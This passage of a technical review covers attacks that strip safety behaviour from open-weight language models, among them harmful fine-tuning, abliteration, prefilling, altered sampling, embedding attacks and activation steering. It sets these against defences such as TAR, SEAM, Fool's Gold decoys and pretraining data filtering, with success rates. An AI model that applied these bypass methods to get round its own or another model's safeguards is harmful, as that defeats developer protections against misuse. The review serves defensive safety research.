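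The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B, using the settings the original papers recommended. TAR reduced the chat version's average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. Four defences left the average within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to below 0.1 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or higher. The researchers suspected that the training data or settings caused some of the damage from CTRL, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data did similar damage.

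#### A weaker attack and larger models

Some of these defences were designed for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack limited to 64 training steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They tuned each defence against this attack, which gave it a better chance than its default settings did. The table shows StrongREJECT scores after the attack. Booster trains a model so that a simulated harmful training step has as little effect as possible.

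| Model | Defence | Weak attack, undefended | Weak attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | A variant of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The result for Qwen3-8B is impressive, but the same defences failed against the full-strength attack, with scores of 0.82 or more in every case. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to stop after 64 steps or to dilute the harmful data. Customers of a fine-tuning API might have to accept such limits, so Booster could be more useful to a provider that hosts the model.

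A smaller set of tests covered larger models, and their size alone did not protect them. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, with 30 combinations of settings, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version scored 0.83. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81.

The study covers defences that preserve refusals. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test models that never learned the dangerous knowledge, for example because it was filtered out of the pretraining data.

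### Resisting abliteration

TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist fine-tuning attacks, but abliteration needs no training. Kuo and colleagues tried abliteration on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained with each defence. The table shows the share of harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark that the models answered.

| Model | Before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
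| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 85% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% |

SEAM's loss depends on gradients, and abliteration doesn't follow gradients, so it never triggers the defense. TAR did better on this benchmark. TAR's figures on two other benchmarks are harder to use because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For one of them, the paper gives TAR's rate after abliteration as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

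These rates also somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version complied. With a single edit chosen on a separate set of requests, the SEAM model answered 58% and the TAR model 6%.

#### Hiding the refusal signal

Abliteration works by finding the refusal direction and removing it, so several teams have tried to make that direction harder to find or easier to replace. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich summarises the main approaches. One trains the model to give longer refusals, which spreads the signal over many token positions. Another, DeepRefusal, repeatedly removes the refusal direction during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Kuo and colleagues' method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), adds a simulated abliteration to the defence's training. They report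 that it reduces the success of abliteration by 10% to 20%. According to Russinovich, 49% to 68% of harmful requests still get through, depending on the variant of abliteration.

Another approach is to plant a decoy. Suppose a model signals refusal along the direction (0, 1), and its developer trains it to add a strong, unrelated signal along (3, 0) whenever a request is harmful. An attacker who compares average activations for harmful and harmless requests then measures a difference of (3, 1), which is (0.95, 0.32) after scaling to length 1. Removing that direction from the refusal signal (0, 1) leaves (−0.3, 0.9), so the signal keeps nine tenths of its strength along the original direction.

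Decoy direction optimization works only if the attacker doesn't re-estimate the direction to allow for the decoy. According to Russinovich's summary, attackers who did re-estimate it succeeded 65% of the time.

### *Fool's Gold*

Russinovich designed his own defence, published in August 2026, on the assumption that the attacker will remove the refusals. He trains the model so that, once the refusals are gone, it answers harmful requests fluently but gets a critical detail wrong.

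The training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 × L_KL

The software simulates abliteration inside the model and, in that state, calculates L_decoy, which rewards plausible wrong answers. It calculates the other two losses, L_refuse and L_KL, with the model in its normal state. L_refuse keeps the original refusals, and L_KL keeps the answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model. A second stage of training samples answers from the attacked model and steers it away from the correct ones that remain.

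Russinovich first trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase, to check that a model can learn behaviour that appears only after an attack. After training under simulated abliteration, the model produced the marker in 0.55% of responses before a real abliteration and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

He then applied the full method to eight models from five families, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After abliteration, between 51% and 90% of those seven models' answers to harmful requests contained a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written. GPT-4.1, a language model, judged the answers. The table shows four of the models. The last column gives the share of 24 requests for which someone could piece together a fully correct answer from 64 attempts.

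| Model | Flawed answers, undefended | Flawed answers, defended | Correct answer recovered from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | Not measurable |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

About half of Qwen3.5-27B's answers are wrong, but the errors vary from answer to answer while the correct details recur, so repeated sampling defeats the defence in most cases. Qwen3-14B tends to repeat the same errors, so combining its answers often produces a confident but wrong answer.

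Further training also weakens the defence. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on harmless data cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83.4% to 42.4%, but the model only became vaguer and stated no more correct details. Fine-tuning on harmful answers from another model cut the share to 29.5%, and the model then gave 38% of the critical details correctly, compared with 52.6% for an undefended stripped model. The defence therefore depends on the attacker having no other good source of information.

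The method also suits only first releases, because an attacker could use any undefended version the developer had already published. It doesn't protect against jailbreak prompts, which leave the model in its normal state and so don't trigger the wrong answers.

There is also an ethical problem, because people download stripped models for many reasons, and some may not know the model has been modified and could get confident falsehoods. A wrong instruction can also be more dangerous than a correct one. In an audit of the answers, Russinovich found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' answers, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. He says that nobody should deploy the method without stronger checks on the false answers, and that developers would have to disclose it. Disclosure would also warn attackers, though they would still have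 to work out which answers are wrong.

### Rules for a fair test

Anyone who claims that a model resists tampering should repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. Under one attack, RepNoise's harm score was 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 with three seeds, while a rival method scored between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise looked like the better defence with the first seed but did worse with the other two.

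Testers should put as much effort into the attack as a real attacker could. They should search for attack settings separately for each model, as Hossain and colleagues did, and increase the amount of training until more of it no longer strengthens the attack. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harm against the number of training steps, which would show whether a defence has stopped an attack or only slowed it.

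Tests should include abliteration as well as fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that they should also include attacks that train nothing, since these take much less compute. Testers should adapt each attack to the defence. An attacker who knows about a planted decoy will look for the real signal, so a test without adapted attacks measures only how well the defence works while it is secret.

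Testers should measure general ability both before and after an attack. The score before the attack shows how much the defence degrades the model for ordinary users, and the score afterwards shows whether the attacker ended up with a useful model. A limit on capability loss that is relative to the defended model can hide the degradation caused by the defence, because a defence that halves the score also lowers the baseline. Testers should also compare at least two judges, given how much TAR's apparent benefit changed with the judge.

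The developer should then claim no more than the test covered. Qi and colleagues compare this with the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that the safe is impossible to open. A similar rating for a model would state the kinds of attack, the number of training steps, the data available to the attacker and the loss of ability that counts as failure.

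## Attacks that leave the weights unchanged

Fine-tuning and abliteration both change a model's weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can often get past its refusals without doing so, because safety training sets only the weights, and the person running the model controls everything else that determines its answers.

| What the user controls | Why changing it can defeat a refusal |
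|---|---|
| The start of the answer | Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, and the user can write those |
| The sampling of words | A refusal may be the most probable answer, but other answers keep some probability |
| The numerical input | The model reads numbers, and the user can enter numbers that no text would produce |
| The internal activations | Software can weaken the refusal signal while the model runs |
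| The filters and system prompt | They are separate from the model, so the user can leave them out |

### Prefilling models hardened against fine-tuning

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. In the toy example of shallow safety training, the model opened with "Sure" only 1% of the time. Prefilling "Sure" makes every answer open that way, which raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.9% to 90%.

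In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested whether TAR and SEAM, two defences against fine-tuning, would also stop prefilling and abliteration. Their abliteration edits the weights, but prefilling does not. They trained defended versions of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and of small Qwen and Gemma models. They prefilled every answer with the same generic opening, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows attack success on two benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B.

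| Benchmark | Version | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

According to the paper's summary, the attacks raised the success rate against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, but the TAR model already answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before the attacks. Abliteration accounted for most of the increase. On the 8B models, prefilling added at most nine percentage points.

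Prefilling had more effect on some smaller models. On the BeaverTails benchmark, it raised the success rate against the SEAM version of the 3B Llama from 3% to 20%. Abliteration alone reached 41%, and the two together reached 80%. Against the SEAM version of a small Qwen model, prefilling raised the success rate from 1% to 34%, while abliteration reached 16%. Prefilling didn't raise the success rate at all against the TAR versions of the 1B and 3B Llama models.

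Kuo and colleagues attribute these results to what the models learned in pretraining. TAR and SEAM are meant to stop an attacker from teaching a model harmful behaviour. But a pretrained model already has a lot of harmful knowledge, so an attacker only has to get it to answer. The results fit this explanation but don't fully test it, because the classifier judged whether answers were harmful and nobody checked whether they were correct.

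The researchers also examined activations in an abliterated 1B Llama. Harmful and harmless requests were clearly distinguishable before the model began to answer. After 128 tokens, the harmful requests it had complied with looked more like harmless ones, and it had refused all the harmful requests that were still distinguishable. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after they stop refusing, because that study measured the signal at the end of the request, before any answer.

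#### Training against abliteration

To simulate abliteration during training, Kuo and colleagues' ART defence computes a refusal direction for every layer and removes the one whose removal most helps the model predict harmful answers. Training then minimises, apart from a small constant,

−log L_harm(θ′) + 2 × L_refuse(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated abliteration. L_harm is the edited model's prediction error on harmful answers, which training pushes up. L_refuse is the unedited model's error on refusals, which training pushes down.

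On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR reduced fine-tuning's success rate to 43%, while abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time.

In that last comparison, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR alone, compared with 26% in the main experiment on the same benchmark. The later test used a different judge and a different set of requests, so comparisons within each experiment are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

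### Prefilling recent reasoning models

Prefilling with a single generic opening is a weak form of the attack. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models, with five versions of each kind for every request. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, and counted an answer only if two judge models both rated it strongly helpful.

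Openings that expressed generic agreement succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across six large recent models. Kuo and colleagues' opening succeeded 10% to 20% of the time on the ordinary 8B Llama, depending on the benchmark. The best kind of opening succeeded 73.7% of the time on average. An attacker who tried all 115 openings would get a harmful answer to nearly every request from nearly every model, though the most resistant model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, answered 75% of the requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

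Some of this success comes from the number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers submitted each one 115 times without prefilling.

Several of these models write out their reasoning before a final answer, and the researchers usually prefilled the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models often produced harmful content in the reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these responses as successful attacks because the harmful content was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

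OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more resistant. With its reasoning prefilled, it answered only 25% of the requests and refused most of the rest after noting that they weren't allowed. When the researchers skipped the reasoning stage, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of requests, but the model became much worse at difficult problems. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 percentage points depending on the opening. An opening tailored to the model succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered its mathematics accuracy by only 4.8 points.

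Struppek and colleagues see progress in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Thinking, which have stronger safeguards than earlier models. But the tailored openings took the researchers little effort, so these safeguards would probably not delay a determined attacker for long.

### Changed sampling

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. The software divides each token's raw score zᵢ by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). Suppose that at T = 1 a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with compliance 1% of the time. At T = 2, the odds of refusal fall from 99 to 1 to their square root, about 10 to 1, so the model opens with compliance about 9% of the time.

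Repeating a prompt works even without changing the temperature. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts will do so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how often repeated attempts at 100 harmful requests succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B. Fifty attempts per request produced a harmful answer to 46% of the requests, and 1,000 attempts to 65%. If every request had been equally likely to succeed on each attempt, 1,000 attempts would have worked on nearly all of them, so the model must refuse some requests almost every time. Raising the temperature helped only up to about the neutral value of 1, after which the answers quickly became incoherent.

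Repeated attempts also make other attacks more effective. Beyer and colleagues optimised adversarial suffixes against the version of Llama 2 7B that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful openings. The attack succeeded on 4% of requests with one attempt each and on 52% with fifty. Under the same attack, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one attempt per request but less safe with fifty. Testing each request only once can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

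Raising the temperature also weakens safeguards in reasoning models. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that a small model in the DeepSeek-R1 series fell from 30% to under 20% on the paper's safety measure as the temperature rose. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), attacks succeeded more often at higher temperatures, even against models trained to judge a request's safety before reasoning about it.

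The rule that limits which tokens the software may choose can also affect whether a model gives harmful answers. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set share. Top-k sampling always keeps a fixed number of tokens, however improbable. If the first token of a refusal has 99% of the probability, a top-p rule set at 95% allows nothing else, but a top-k rule that keeps ten tokens still allows other openings. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B much more easily under top-k. *SafeChain* found that neither rule made much difference, probably because it sampled answers normally, whereas the other study searched for harmful ones.

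### Embedding attacks

A model converts each token of a request into a list of numbers called an embedding. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each position in a text prompt can have only one of 32,000 embeddings. Someone with the weights can skip the text and enter any numbers. They can also adjust those numbers gradually, as in training, which is much easier than searching through combinations of words.

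Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, froze the model's weights and added a few artificial embeddings, e, after the request. They then solved

minimise over e: loss(model(request, e), compliant opening)

Embedding attacks resemble fine-tuning, except that they change the model's input instead of its weights. A single set of embeddings can work on many requests. In one study, researchers optimised a set on 130 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and tested it on the rest of the dataset. It succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% for fine-tuning, and needed a quarter as much memory as fine-tuning. The researchers measured success by searching the answers for refusal phrases and didn't check whether the answers were correct.

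They did check correctness in another experiment, on a version of Llama 2 that developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly and the altered one 3.6%. Embedding attacks raised the altered model's score to as much as 30.9%, but this counts a question as answered if any of several attempts was right, while the original model had one attempt. Simply sampling 100 answers to each question recovered 27.8%, so the altered model still had much of the knowledge, and it was fairly easy to reach.

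Fine-tuning recovers suppressed knowledge more reliably than attacks that leave the weights unchanged. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eleven attacks, including prompts, embeddings, changes to activations and fine-tuning, on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to suppress dangerous biology knowledge. Fine-tuning was especially effective, although it took no more than 16 steps. The better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

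One suppression method had lowered the model's score on a biology test from 70% to 24%. The best prompt attack raised it to 38%, and the best attack on the model's internals or weights restored it to 71%. This is consistent with Schwinn and colleagues' comparison, which counted refusals. A few artificial embeddings may be enough to change how an answer begins, but not to repair knowledge that training has disrupted throughout the model.

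### Editing activations while the model runs

Arditi and colleagues first removed the refusal direction from activations at run time, then made the change permanent in the weights. Developers use the same kind of intervention, called activation steering, for ordinary purposes such as changing a model's style. They add a vector s to the activations, which changes the component along the refusal direction r by r·s. In the earlier toy example, r = (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful request had the activation (2, 1), with a component of 2 along r. Adding s = (−1, 0) for an unrelated purpose lowers that component to 1.4 and unintentionally weakens the refusal signal.

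*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested steering on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights and found that the loss of safety correlated with this overlap. Steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding simple jailbreak prompts raised it to 80%. According to *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering vectors learned from harmless data make a model less likely to begin its response with a refusal, and move its representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones. Steering can therefore weaken safeguards unintentionally, much as benign fine-tuning can.

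### Comparison with fine-tuning

Most of these attacks last only as long as the user keeps applying them, whereas fine-tuning and abliteration produce a modified model file that anyone can run with standard software.

| Method | What the attacker keeps | Effect on answers | Possible on a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Nothing, unless software adds the opening each time | Small loss if the model still reasons, large if it doesn't | Only if the provider lets customers start the answer |
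| Changed sampling | Nothing | Incoherent if too random | Repeated requests, yes; settings, only if the provider offers them |
| Embedding attack | A short list of numbers for one model | Correctness mostly unchecked | No, if the service accepts only text |
| Activation edits | A vector that software must apply | Varies with the vector and its strength | Only if the provider offers steering |
| Leaving out filters | Nothing to keep | None | No, because the provider runs them |
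| Fine-tuning | New weights or a small add-on | Little loss with good settings | Yes, through a fine-tuning API |

Prefilling also tends to need more attempts than abliteration. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with abliterated versions of three models. Given five attempts per request, the abliterated models answered 78.2% to 98.3% of requests, roughly what prefilling achieved with all 115 openings.

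Neither prefilling nor abliteration consistently gave better answers. A judge model, GPT-5.2, preferred the prefilled gpt-oss-120b's answers to the abliterated version's in 86.9% of comparisons. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it preferred the abliterated versions' answers in 85.8% and 92.2% of comparisons. The judge rated clarity, completeness and depth, and nobody verified the facts.

Of these attacks, prefilling depends least on local access. Struppek and colleagues note that several providers' APIs support it for legitimate uses, such as setting the format of an answer. A provider can withdraw the feature or scan the answers that follow a prefill. Repeated sampling is harder to prevent because any customer can ask the same question again, but the provider sees every attempt and can limit or block an account that keeps sending the same harmful request.

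## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Prefilling, abliteration and harmful fine-tuning all draw out information that a model learned in training. A developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the pretraining text. If someone then stripped the model's safeguards, it would comply with harmful requests, but its answers would contain little dangerous knowledge.

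*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of this idea. It first appeared as a preprint in August 2025, from a team at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep them ignorant of weapons-related biology. They measured the models' knowledge of it with the biology questions from WMDP, the proxy test that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR.

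### Filtering in two stages

Running a good classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of compute, so the researchers first filtered by keyword. A language model compiled 6,178 technical terms from papers on the sensitive subjects, and a program searched every document for them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.

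Documents with two or more listed terms went to the second stage, a small classifier that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimated how likely each text was to cover the sensitive subjects, and the filter removed anything that scored above about 0.01, a threshold that heavily favoured removal. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

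The second stage exists because the word list flags many harmless documents. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive.

The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter used only the word list and dropped every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but applied both filtering stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text, so the filtered models still trained on 550 billion tokens.

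### What the filtered models knew

Many WMDP questions can be answered from the options alone. Three other models each got at least half of the questions right without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that all three models could answer this way and kept 868. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options side by side and is scored on which answer it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% in both formats.

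| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored at or barely above the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden. On multiple choice, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because some questions still reward test-taking tricks. General ability hardly changed, and the weak filter's gain there came almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

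The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best post-training defence they compared, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations whenever a sensitive subject comes up. Filtering did worse than circuit breaking only against attacks on the model's internal activations, when tested with multiple-choice questions.

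In a University of Oxford announcement, Stephen Casper, one of the study's leaders, said that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training. The paper is more cautious, noting that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The harder part may be finding good training data. WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, but nobody knows how much material a real attacker would need.

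### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. Methods include circuit breaking and RMU. RMU pushes the model's activations on sensitive text towards a random vector while keeping its other activations as they were. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, fine-tuning almost completely reversed RMU. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of harmful fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo current unlearning methods.

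This is probably because unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place and disrupts the model's access to it. O'Brien and colleagues found good evidence for this by fine-tuning their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the test. The models protected by circuit breaking rapidly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles can't have taught the first group the answers, so those models must still have had them.

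Jain and colleagues' toy models kept their old abilities when fine-tuned, but a model trained on filtered data has no hidden ability to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

### Filtering single words, and training against the subject

Removing whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text and still misses the occasional dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They replaced the words their classifier marked as sensitive with a placeholder and kept the rest of the document. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of general biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

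One way to measure the effect of filtering is to estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering left the model about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing, and token filtering reduced this to one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger ones. But the 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure how hard it is to put the knowledge back. To regain it, the largest model with token filtering needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one treated with RMU, and the one with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

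Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained the model against the subject during pretraining. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the tokens, then used some of the removed text as a negative example. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, there are two kinds of step:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × gradient of the loss on the remaining text

suppression step, once every 50 ordinary steps: θ ← θ + cη × gradient of the loss on medical text

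Here θ is the weights, η is the learning rate and c, usually 5, sets the strength of the suppression. The minus sign makes the model better at predicting ordinary text, and the plus sign makes it worse at predicting medical text. The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical papers they had to fine-tune each model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
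|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression lasted 20 times as long as document filtering in the larger model, with little loss of general ability. Filtering alone offered little protection, since the 100,000 tokens in the first row are roughly the length of a novel. Even the 2.09 million tokens in the last row are only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

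These numbers are very different from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but to answer questions about particular facts it has to learn those facts. The 1.03-billion-weight model also had less knowledge to recover, since an unfiltered model of that size doesn't know much medicine. Still, a claim that filtering resists tampering is hard to interpret without knowing how recovery was measured.

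### What developers have done

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mention such filtering gives precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, with filters for particular harms left to later versions.

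OpenAI is the most informative exception, and its result was disappointing. For gpt-oss, it reused its GPT-4o filters, which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full biology data. Once OpenAI had removed both models' refusals, they also scored about the same on biology. The paper concludes that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins", though it adds that attackers may not get quick wins from putting the biology data back either.

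Halving the data is a much weaker measure than what O'Brien and colleagues did. A model can learn a fact from a few documents, so a model trained on half of them may still learn most of the knowledge. The two models compared may also have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison shows that a developer's statement that it filtered the training data isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and that someone has to test for it.

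Filtering is more established in models of genes and proteins than in language models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open also left out a large set of viral proteins. The study set out to test how well this filtering resists tampering in such models, which nobody had yet done.

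### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a sensitive paper, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An attacker could use a search tool to supply such material on a larger scale. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from answering well with the abstract, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may be worse at finding and judging sources, as human beginners are, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

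Some dangerous knowledge is also useful. A model that can't recognise a security flaw can neither exploit nor repair it, which is why Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an open question. They also conclude from the research so far that filtering works for whole scientific fields but less well for narrow topics within them. Filtering out a whole field can also remove knowledge of related fields. In *DETER*, the models lost some knowledge of biology along with medicine, though much less of it.

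Many harms don't require rare knowledge. A model can write an insulting message or a fraudulent email with ordinary language skills, which no filter can remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training text, but not for tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests.

Filtering also has to happen before training. A developer may not find a gap in the filter until the end of a long run, and can't fix it then without training the model again. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 processors, and all the pretraining for the project ran under a contract worth $476,000. Those models are small, and retraining the largest ones would cost far more. Retraining also wouldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

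### Safety pretraining and abliteration

Some developers use pretraining to teach safe behaviour as well as to leave out dangerous knowledge. The Safety Pretraining project did this with SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights. It kept only text that classifiers rated safe, rewrote some unsafe text as educational material, tagged harmful content, and added conversations in which the assistant refuses. The project released versions of the model trained with different combinations of these methods.

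Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether the results survive abliteration. They gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests to six of these versions and four ordinary open-weight models, with and without removing a refusal direction while the model ran. The version with filtering and rewritten text refused harmful requests most often before the edit but lost many of those refusals after it. Adding either the tags or the refusal conversations reduced the loss, and the version with everything lost the least. They conclude that safety holds up better when training spreads it over several signals.

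The attack may have been too weak to support that conclusion. The researchers subtracted each set's own average from its activations before looking for the direction, which removes the difference between harmful and harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues used. Their edit also had no effect on Qwen3, although Orr's tool removed nearly all of Qwen3 8B's refusals. The paper also calls training on refusals alone the most fragile approach, but none of the six versions was trained that way.

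Safety pretraining did less well against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from the same project and found that the filtered ones were not consistently more resistant than the unfiltered ones. Their distinction between facts and tendencies would predict this result, since the project mostly aimed to change how the model behaves.

### Can an ignorant model recognise misuse?

A model trained on filtered data may fail to recognise dangers it has never read about. Earlier work on toxic language supports this concern, since models pretrained on less of it were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond well. On this view, a developer should let the model learn the dangerous material and then teach it how to handle requests about it.

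Rathi and Radford tested how filtering affects a developer's ability to control a model by training their 1.8-billion-weight models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and was not noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering can therefore make a model easier or harder to control, depending on how the developer does it.

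The researchers think the token-filtered model succeeded because its task was simple. It only had to tell subjects it had seen from subjects it hadn't, whereas toxic language consists of ordinary words that every model has seen. As this explanation would predict, the filtered models struggled to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer could therefore probably train such a model to refuse a whole forbidden field, but not to refuse only the dangerous questions in it.

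## OpenAI's worst-case tests before the release of gpt-oss

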